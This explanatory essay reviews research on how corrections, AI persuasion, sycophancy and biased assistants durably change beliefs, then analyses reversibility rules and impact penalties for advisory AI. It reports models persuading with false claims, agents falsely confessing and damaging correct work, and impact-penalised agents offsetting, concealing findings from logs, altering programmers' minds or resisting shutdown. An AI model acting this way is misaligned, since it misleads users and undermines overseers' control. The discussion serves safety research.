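The idea that earlier conclusions survive is the oldest of the three. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert describe how people store conclusions before the correction arrives and then cannot find and change them all. If so, a fast correction should work better than a slow one, because people have had less time to draw conclusions. But in the 1994 experiments, readers who got the correction immediately used the withdrawn message as often as those who got it later. Walter and Tukachinsky, however, found in pooled results that corrections worked less well after a delay.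 The firefighter study also suggests that conclusions people work out themselves are hard to change. Earlier conclusions probably contribute in many cases, but the warehouse story shows that people can also draw new ones from a claim they know was withdrawn.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested whether the lasting influence of a withdrawn claim arises when people take in a story or when they recall it. They had 435 people in Britain read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. The researchers described each man either as a journalist with a record of accuracy or as a blogger who had got things wrong. Some participants read these descriptions just before each man's statement,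 while others read them only after answering questions about how they understood the events. All rated their agreement with the accusation 45 minutes later.

Among people who knew in advance how credible the sources were, the accusation had more lasting influence if the accuser was credible and less if the retractor was. Credibility made no difference among those who found out afterwards, even though they had the information long before the final ratings. If continued influence depended only on what people recall when they answer, the later information should have mattered too. People therefore seem to build a claim into their picture of events as they read, and not to adjust it when they learn that the source was poor. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that this account does not explain on its own, so recall may still play a part.

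### How much a good correction can do

The retraction in the waterworks experiment lowered agreement with the accusation on all nine questions that the researchers asked both before and after it. This is the usual result. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that people who read a correction typically rely on the false claim less than people who read only the claim, though often still more than people who never read the claim. *How to Unring the Bell*, a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, found that corrections reduce belief in misinformation by a moderate amount. They worked less well in politics and marketing than in health, and less well on real misinformation than on stories made up for an experiment. Experiments with invented stories, such as the warehouse fire, may therefore somewhat overstate how well corrections work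 outside the laboratory.

Psychologists used to worry that corrections would often backfire and strengthen false beliefs. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) reports that later evidence has made researchers more cautious about this claim, and that a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín did not find corrections to be counterproductive in general. Whether corrections do much good is more controversial for scientific topics. Butler and colleagues criticized that meta-analysis in "Corrections are effective for science misinformation", and Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

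Walter and Tukachinsky's results suggest that a correction works better if it gives a coherent account of what happened, fits the audience's existing view of the world, and comes from whoever made the false claim. It works less well if that source seemed credible or had repeated the claim many times. The newspaper in the restaurant example is therefore well placed to correct its own report, particularly if it can say where the food poisoning came from. Almost all of these factors work against a stranger correcting a political rumour that people have heard for years.

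Warning people in advance helps a little. In the 2010 study, participants who first read a detailed description of continued influence relied less on the outdated information, but they did not stop using it.

How long these effects last is less clear. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still improved people's beliefs two weeks later. It also cites corrections of false beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada whose effects disappeared within weeks. The harm can fade as well, because people forget rumours as easily as they forget corrections. A person's beliefs after a year may depend on whether she forgets the rumour or the correction first. The fire and waterworks experiments can't show this, because participants answered either straight after the story or within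 the hour.

A correction can also change a belief without changing what people do. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* describes a randomised trial by Nyhan and colleagues in which corrections reduced false beliefs about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to be vaccinated.

In favourable conditions, a correction can bring people's beliefs close to those of someone who never saw the claim. If the newspaper corrects itself quickly and names the real culprit, the reader of the restaurant report might end up with nearly the same opinion of the food as her neighbours. She will still have read the report, and the correction will not restore a birthday dinner she cancelled in the meantime.

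### When the withdrawn message is true

The newspaper can do all this only because its report was false. If the report had been accurate, and the paper had withdrawn it because a source had spoken in confidence, the editor would have no error to admit and no other culprit to name, and could only ask readers to ignore what they had read.

American judges regularly face this problem when jurors have already seen or heard evidence that the judge rules inadmissible. The judge can give an instruction to disregard, which tells jurors to ignore that evidence (Sklansky, 2013). Such evidence is sometimes unreliable, but it can also be accurate, as when the police find a real murder weapon in an illegal search.

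Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove this influence. Such studies mostly use volunteers who decide a mock case, and real jurors may take the instruction more seriously. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeal courts have repeatedly accepted the instruction as sufficient protection for a defendant's constitutional rights.

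Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence seems to depend a good deal on why the judge excluded it. *Effective?* (2019), a post on a blog about juries, cites a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which jurors disregarded evidence that the judge excluded because it was not credible, but not evidence that the judge excluded on a legal technicality. Learning that a confession is unreliable gives jurors a reason to change their minds, much as a correction does. A believable confession is still believable if the police obtained it unlawfully, and a juror may feel that it would be wrong to acquit someone she thinks is guilty. She then understands and remembers the instruction but doesn't think she should follow it.

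Jurors who try to ignore inadmissible evidence can still give it too much weight, or they can overcorrect for it. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a review for trial lawyers, says that the judge's order can strengthen the effect of the evidence, presumably by drawing attention to it, and that some jurors try so hard to be fair that they lean towards the defendant. Neither group reaches the verdict it would have reached without the evidence, because a juror who has heard a confession cannot know what she would have thought without it.

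## How lasting is the influence of AI systems on what people believe?

To estimate what people would have thought without an AI system's message, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to the system and others to have a neutral conversation or none. They compare the groups straight away and again weeks or months later. Most of these experiments measure stated attitudes, meaning people's answers to survey questions. A few measure behaviour, such as what people give, buy or decide.

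### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

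The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the proposals and were paid to research them. They had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in points |
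|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | 13 to 14 |

The coaching did not reliably make debaters more persuasive, even though they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their past conversations.

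The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

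Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. About two thirds of the people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), so roughly 14 per cent of its influence on stated attitudes remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up. However, people who had talked to an AI were no more or less likely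 to return than those who had talked to a human.

An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 19 points and the rest went back to their old views. Because the follow-up measured only people's opinions, it can't show whether they had forgotten the AI's arguments or remembered them but no longer found them convincing.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to donate, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The charity still had the money from the first round, though the influence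 had faded. A vote or a resignation would likewise remain in effect after the person's opinion had changed back.

### How quickly the effect fades

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In the part of the study with a follow-up, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o on stated attitudes remained after a month.

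If people kept 40 per cent of the effect each month, they would have about one ten-thousandth of it left after ten months. The later experiments found far more than that. The effect may therefore fade quickly at first and then much more slowly, leaving a small part that lasts. This comparison is rough, because the two projects used different models and issues and the later figure has a wide margin of error.

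The 2025 project also shows that making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. An automated checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. The most persuasive instruction told a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A likely explanation is that when a model has to produce many facts, it gets a larger share of them wrong. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because another model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up.

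The follow-ups give one figure for true and false claims together, so they don't show which kind's influence fades faster. That matters for undoing the influence, because corrections work only on false claims.

### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

Political opinions seem to drift back, but a well-known experiment on conspiracy beliefs found no such drift. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. People's stated belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the paper as quoted by Nieman Lab.

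The claims the AI used to persuade people were also unusually accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of them as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* points out that most participants still believed the theory after the drop in belief. The article quotes Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, who thinks the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain after the conversation. A rating of one theory can't show whether he is right, since a person might give up one conspiracy theory and take up another.

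Later studies have mostly examined why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect still appeared when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also held when people thought the AI was human. These results make it unlikely that people simply defer to a machine. But *Just the Facts* measured belief immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show how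 long the change lasts.

Facts can't fully explain why the drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, because facts also drove the political persuasion that mostly faded. One possible explanation is that people hear arguments against the AI's position on taxes or immigration every week from friends and newspapers, while somebody who has dropped a theory about the moon landings may not hear it defended again for months. Another is that the AI answered each person's own reasons for the belief, which left them with fewer reasons to return to it. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of belief using the same people, model and delay.

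Studies of other beliefs give a mixed picture:

- **Myths.** In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor at first corrected people's mistaken beliefs better than a textbook passage did. Two months later much of that advantage had gone, though both groups still did better than people who had received no correction.
- **Intellectual humility.** *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) had 400 participants, some of whom went through a guided reflection with an AI. Their scores for humility rose moderately, and the rise was the same size 14 days later.
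- **Moral judgements.** *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) retested 47 people after 14 to 16 days. Its title promises more than two weeks can show, and the paper itself calls for follow-ups over months or years.

People who accept an AI's corrections don't necessarily get better at spotting falsehoods themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged whether items were true or false before, during and after conversations with an AI over four weeks. The AI consistently corrected their mistakes during the conversations. But when participants judged new items alone afterward in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week, and faster than their accuracy at the start of sessions. The paper suggests dependence on the AI or tiredness as causes.

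### Errors that outlast the tool

In all these experiments, somebody chose what the AI should argue for. An AI can also influence people without anyone intending it, by making the same mistake many times in front of them.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The rule was easy. For half of the volunteers, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive. Some volunteers also saw a recommendation on each picture, supposedly from an AI. It was correct except on pictures with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light, where it was always wrong, as anyone who looked carefully could see.

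In the second of three experiments, which had 199 participants, people who saw the recommendations got 35 per cent of those pictures wrong, compared with 6 per cent of people working alone. The recommendations then stopped, and everyone classified 25 more pictures without help. The people who had used the AI still got 18 per cent of the difficult pictures wrong, compared with 5 per cent in the other group. The error also carried over to five new pictures that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no right answer. The people who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its error for 2.91 of the five on average, compared with 2.15 in the other group.

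In the third experiment, some people started with the AI and others started alone. Those who started with the AI got 37 per cent of the difficult pictures wrong while they had it and 33 per cent after it was switched off, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who started alone got 7 per cent wrong, but their error rate rose to 37 per cent once the AI's recommendations appeared, so practising alone first did not protect them. About four fifths of the participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

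These results are more convincing as evidence of influence because they concern behaviour rather than stated opinions, but they are weaker evidence that the influence lasts. Vicente and Matute describe long-term effects, but the unaided pictures came directly after the assisted ones in the same task. Their two explanations also differ on how long the errors would last. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, in which case the errors should soon disappear. Or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, in which case the errors could last until somebody points them out.

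*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study from clinical practice, by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out what the model relied on. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task and with a widely used image generator.

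A hospital that discovers a fault in its AI model can replace the model overnight, but its doctors may go on making the old model's mistakes. The hospital would have to realise that they had picked up the error, then retrain them too.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Many people now write with software that suggests how to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges then rated the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own attitudes.

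Both measures moved towards the assistant's side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people were about twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and that most did not notice its bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. When AIhub published its account, the team was still studying how long the effects last.

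A larger project, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with 2,582 participants, tested whether telling people about the slant reduces its effect. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reprints the abstract. Stated attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. They moved further than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so seeing the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect. Warning people before they used the assistant did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterwards. The failure of telling them afterwards looks like belief perseverance, as in the suicide-note experiment. Writers who learn that the software was slanted still have the arguments they chose to accept or typed themselves.

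Warnings seem to work better in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports, in its full title, that such a warning "mitigates human acquisition of AI bias". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations in which ChatGPT argued against a common misconception and for the view most academic economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Warning people of such bias also has a drawback, since it made them less willing to accept a view most experts share.

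The type of warning may explain some of these differences. Someone warned that a diagnostic tool makes mistakes can count the cells in the picture herself, but someone warned that her writing assistant is biased has no similar way to check what she would have written without it. Disclosing only that an AI is involved seems to do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and in *Just the Facts* people changed their minds even when they knew that this was the AI's purpose.

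*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested later disclosure on something closer to a real purchase. Participants chose a book, with an AI steering some of the choices. The researchers then explained the experiment's purpose and let people keep the book or take a cash bonus. The share who kept it fell by between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. That is a small change, given that people could reverse the choice at no cost. But some of them probably liked the book, so not everyone who kept it was necessarily still under the AI's influence.

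### Flattery and months of use

All the experiments so far involved one conversation or a few short sessions, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. The chatbot often agrees with them, and researchers call it sycophancy when it does so without good reason.

Flattery can change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gave 804 people stories about personal conflicts in which most observers thought the person in the participant's position was in the wrong. Participants who read an AI reply that took their side rated themselves as more in the right than those who read a reply that did not. In another experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds, and the effect was about half as large but still clear. Neither experiment shows whether participants held the same view a month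 later.

Experiments that measure decisions have used even shorter conversations. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one for two and a half to four minutes before making their final choice.

The studies that follow people for longer tend to measure something other than beliefs. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users wanted more contact with other people after one and two weeks, but not after three. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also measured loneliness, along with time spent with other people, emotional dependence and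 problematic use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people's feelings about human interaction changed over time in the way its title describes.

So the evidence is thinnest where ordinary use is heaviest. Hackenburg and colleagues say they don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each conversation moves somebody by 10 points, and that 40 per cent of her total shift remains a month later. After one conversation she is 4 points from her original view at the end of the month. If she has a similar conversation every month, the shift that remains just before the next one approaches

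(0.4 × 10) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points,

and it stays there for as long as the conversations continue. The true figure could be lower, because an argument may lose its force the fifth time she hears it, or higher, because people often remember what they hear repeatedly. If she stopped, most of the shift would presumably fade, but no experiment has followed people through months of such conversations and then watched what happened when they ended.

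This line of research has no measurements beyond ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their follow-up as longer than any earlier one for persuasion by conversational AI, and the earlier ones stopped at one or two months. It is also unclear how far the results apply outside paid surveys, because few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. But people who choose to talk to a chatbot may trust it more than participants in an experiment do.

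### When changed opinions become training data

Developers train language models largely on human writing, so a change in people's views could carry over into later models. If a writing assistant makes its users somewhat more favourable to social media, they publish posts that say so. When a developer trains the next model on those posts, that model may favour social media slightly more than it otherwise would, and shift its own users' views in the same direction.

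Suppose that the first model shifts its users by *s* points, and that a fraction *r* of any shift reaches the users of the next model by this route. If every later model passes on the same fraction, the total shift is

*s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *r*),

provided that *r* is less than 1. A first shift of 2 points grows to only about 2.2 if *r* is 0.1, but to 10 if *r* is 0.8. If *r* were 1 or more, the shift would keep growing until something else stopped it.

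Nobody appears to have measured *r*, or to have traced a change in people's views from one real model through their writing into another. The evidence covers only separate steps. Jakesch and colleagues showed that a slanted assistant changes what people write, and *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows that biased systems make people more biased. *r* may be small because most of a shift in opinion fades within months, users of rival models may be pushed in different directions, and new posts are a small part of the text that developers use. However, a post keeps the opinion its author held when she wrote it, even if she later changes her mind.

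A developer who discovers the slant can correct the assistant but can't easily remove the slant's influence from the training data. A filter for AI-generated text might catch posts a machine wrote, but it would probably miss posts people wrote themselves after the assistant changed their minds. Asking those people would not help much, because most of them never noticed the slant.

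## Can an AI that advises people be limited to reversible actions?

Suppose a laboratory wants a research AI that can do no lasting damage, so it lets the AI take only reversible actions. The AI may edit files that have backups and run programs on a sealed machine. Sooner or later a scientist will want to know what it has found, and the rule then leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. The AI may take only reversible actions.
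2. Showing a person an output is an action, and it changes what she knows or believes.
3. The AI cannot fully undo that change.
4. Therefore the AI may not show anyone an output.

The first three statements imply the fourth, and an adviser that obeys the fourth is useless because nobody ever hears its advice. Exempting answers and applying the rule only to everything else the AI does would exempt all its influence, because an advisory AI's answers are its only intended effect on the world.

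The exemption also weakens the rule where it still applies. An AI that is not allowed to delete a backup can tell the scientist that the backup is corrupt and that she should delete it. She then deletes it, and the AI has kept to its rule.

### How existing systems treat answers

Designers of AI agents mostly exempt answers from reversibility limits without discussing it, and they have little choice. For example, the gate built by Kang and colleagues scores every external side effect at zero, so it would block every reply if it counted replies as side effects.

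In their theory of interrupting agents, Zhai and colleagues track what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world, but not what the user has learned. Their agent streams its work to the user, yet they class its streamed reasoning as affecting only the agent itself. They also treat the user's interruptions as unpredictable events from outside. But in their own motivating example, the intermediate outputs cause the interruption, because the user watches them and realises that the agent is going in the wrong direction.

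*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gives some idea of what a gate on actions lets through. It studies agents whose users falsely accuse them of mistakes. An agent may confess to a mistake it did not make, and may then damage correct work by "fixing" it. One remedy was a gate that blocked destructive tool calls until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time.

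In tests with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate cut needless corrections to files by about 72 per cent but false confessions by only about 41 per cent. A written instruction to produce new evidence before reversing any verified work prevented slightly fewer needless corrections, but it cut false confessions by more than half. The gate could not stop a false confession directly, because a confession is only text. A user who believes the confession may then undo the correct work herself.

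### Which premise is wrong?

The second premise, that showing someone an output changes her, is nearly always true. Even a reader who is told what she already knows learns that the AI agrees with her, although in the logic of announcements such a message rules out no possibilities. Silence can change her too. If she knows that the AI stays silent only when the news is bad, she learns from its silence that the news is bad. If she asks whether a dose of medicine is safe and gets no reply, she may take it anyway.

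The third premise is that the AI can't fully undo the change. Even a good correction leaves the reader with the memory of what it corrected. People do revise their beliefs, and most of the AI's effect in the political persuasion experiments faded within months, but it faded without the AI undoing anything. So the premise holds, though what remains may be trivial. For example, someone who asks an AI for the time has no reason to want to undo having learned it.

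That leaves the first premise to give up, at least for the person who asks for advice. She asks because she wants the advice to change what she thinks or does. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about robots. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room makes an irreversible change, and so does one that breaks eggs for an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible change forbids both, even when someone wants the omelette.

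Changing the belief the scientist asked about is like breaking the eggs. The AI may also change her in ways she didn't ask for, such as by making her trust it too much or think poorly of a colleague, and those changes are more like breaking the vase. Both kinds of change are irreversible, so the laboratory needs a test other than reversibility to tell them apart.

### Would consent and accuracy be enough?

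Suppose the laboratory allows the AI to give only answers that are true and that the person asked for. This rule would prevent the AI from adding an argument about immigration to an answer about train times. It would also exclude the invented facts that persuasive models sometimes produce.

Consent is harder to get for information than for most things, because nobody can inspect an answer before agreeing to learn it. A patient can read about an operation before she agrees to it, but she can agree to an answer only from a description, such as "the result of your genetic test". That may be enough for most questions, but it doesn't cover influence she doesn't notice, as with the writers who did not see that their assistant favoured one side. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence, because the AI might have got it by changing her standards.

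She can also consent only for herself. If the test finds an inherited disease, she has learned something about her brother without his consent. If she asks how to make a virus more infectious, the people it might kill have not consented to the risk.

Accuracy is easier to check, sometimes by machine. But an AI can mislead people with true statements if it picks only those that favour one side. Some true answers, such as a working bomb design, are also more dangerous than false ones.

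Neither the consent test nor the accuracy test measures whether a change can be reversed. An accurate answer to a willing reader is at least as hard to undo as a lie, because corrections work only on false claims. Consent and accuracy are reasons to accept an irreversible change, but to apply them, somebody has to judge whether the change is good for the reader and for everyone else it affects.

Honesty and competence may be the right standard for an AI that advises people. We judge teachers and doctors by that standard, even though they change people irreversibly every day. But the reversibility rule appealed to engineers because it seemed to spare them from judging honesty and competence. If they misjudge an answer, they can't undo its effect on the reader.

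### Counting the reader in an impact penalty

Researchers have tried to soften the rule without asking anyone to judge each change. An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that counts against it the changes it makes to the world. Krakovna and colleagues write the AI's total reward for a step as

*r* − *βd*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *β* sets how much that matters. The baseline might be the state in which the AI started, or the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing. A robot under this penalty would still break eggs if the reward for the omelette were high enough, but would walk round the vase because that costs only a few seconds.

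The paper's own measure of *d* is called relative reachability. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the ease with which the AI can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the AI is already there, smaller if the journey takes more steps, and 0 if the AI can never get there. If *s* is the current state, *b* the baseline and *N* the number of possible states, then

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0), summed over every state *z*.

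The measure is the average, across all possible states, of how much harder each state is to reach now than it would have been from the baseline. States that are no harder to reach count as zero.

Suppose the AI's model of the world contains one file, which is in its old or new version, and one reader, who either has or hasn't seen the AI's answer. That makes four states. For simplicity, count a state as 1 if the AI can reach it at all. While the AI stays silent, it can reach all four. Once the reader has seen the answer, the AI can no longer reach the two states in which she hasn't, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. Editing the file has a *d* of 0 because the AI can change it back.

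If the designer leaves the reader out of the model, only the two versions of the file remain, and answering also scores 0. The formula therefore reproduces the original dilemma, because the designer's choice of states determines whether an answer is penalized heavily or not at all.

Including the reader also means that harmless and dangerous facts score the same. Suppose the AI has ten facts it could tell her, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states of her knowledge. Telling her any one fact puts half of those states out of reach and scores 0.5, whether the fact is the laboratory's opening hours or a way to make a virus more infectious. Telling her all ten scores 0.999, so the other nine together add slightly less than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. With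 suitable weights, the virus fact would score far higher than the opening hours, but somebody has to make the value judgements behind those weights.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the AI's own ability to achieve various goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a list of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total score that the AI could expect on that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) is the same figure if it does nothing for one step. The AI then receives

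*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The first term is the reward for the task. The fraction adds up how much the AI's ability to pursue each extra goal would rise or fall, and divides the total by what that ability would be if it did nothing. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are three extra goals, and the AI could score 10 on each if it stayed silent. Instead, it tells the scientist how to cut the laboratory's costs, and she spends the savings on faster computers for it. It could now score 13, 11 and 10. The changes add up to 4, so the fraction is 4/30, or about 0.13. With *λ* at 0.67, the paper's usual setting, the penalty is about 0.09. If the AI instead convinces her of a false theory about the Roman Empire, the penalty may be zero, because the measure counts a change in her only if it affects what the AI can do.

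In the forum post that first proposed the method, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, considered measuring what people can achieve instead, but he thought this would be complicated and that the AI's own abilities worked better as a stand-in. Measuring the AI's abilities makes sense if the main worry is that an AI will gain power or resist correction. An AI that talked the scientist out of switching it off would receive a large penalty, because it could then achieve far more than if it had stayed silent, so the method does cover one important kind of persuasion.

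Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, and it had the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability had the best outcome in three and an ordinary learning agent in two. The people in these worlds are markers that the AI can bump into or block. They don't read or believe anything, so the tests don't show how either measure would treat advice.

### Incentives to hide work or change people back

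If an impact penalty does count what people believe, it may encourage the AI to do things nobody wants. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks at the end, and the AI gets a reward for taking the vase off. In one baseline, the AI never acts and the vase breaks. Several versions of the penalty that used this baseline counted the intact vase as a change, so the AI took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

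An AI adviser could do the same to a reader. It gets a reward for answering her question, but its penalty is measured against a baseline in which she never heard the answer. If her beliefs can move even part of the way back to that baseline, the AI can reduce its penalty by later persuading her that the answer was wrong. In an extreme version found in discussions of low-impact AI, the AI alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed inactive.

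Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. In another of the paper's worlds, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Under two of the three measures, the AI took the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would have changed the world from its starting state. By the same reasoning, an AI designed to keep its reader as she was might keep journals and colleagues away from her.

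Both papers end up favouring a baseline of what would happen if the AI did nothing now, recalculated at every step. This removed both faults in their experiments, but it would still suit an adviser poorly. Suppose the AI discovers on Tuesday that the answer it gave on Monday was wrong. The baseline now includes a misled reader, so correcting her would count as a change and be penalised, while staying silent would not. The AI will leave her misled unless its task reward for corrections is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

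A penalty on changing people also favours flattery, because the answer that changes a reader least is often the one she already believes.

Concealment is a risk under another definition of low impact, which Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe in their review of the field. It counts an action as low-impact if nobody could detect it. More exactly, for every future event *g* in some chosen set,

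*P*(*g* | *a*, *b*) ≈ *P*(*g* | ∅, *b*),

where *a* is the action, ∅ is doing nothing and *b* is the background information. *P* stands for the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign. An AI can satisfy this by doing very little. If it also has a task to finish, it may be able to satisfy it partly by keeping findings out of its log or reporting only what people expected to hear. An ideal reasoner would be hard to fool, but the AI has to estimate what such a reasoner would conclude, and a poor estimate leaves room for hiding.

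These risks to readers are predictions by analogy with offsetting and interference, which appeared in tiny worlds where the researchers could calculate the penalty. Nobody appears to have trained a language model to give advice under such a penalty and checked whether it misleads people.

A designer could try to exempt the effects people want. If an AI cures a disease, we don't want it to hide the cure from patients or keep the death rate where it was. But cured patients go back to work, hospitals lose income and the population grows, so the designer has to decide where the exemption stops. TurnTrout noticed the same problem with other people's actions. If an AI is penalized for effects that run through other people, it has a reason to stop those people from acting. Exempting those effects gives it a reason to get people to do its work instead.

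A commenter on the post argued that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and let the AI do something useful, all at once. Naiff and Goel similarly conclude that measuring impact requires some account of what matters to people. In their example, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

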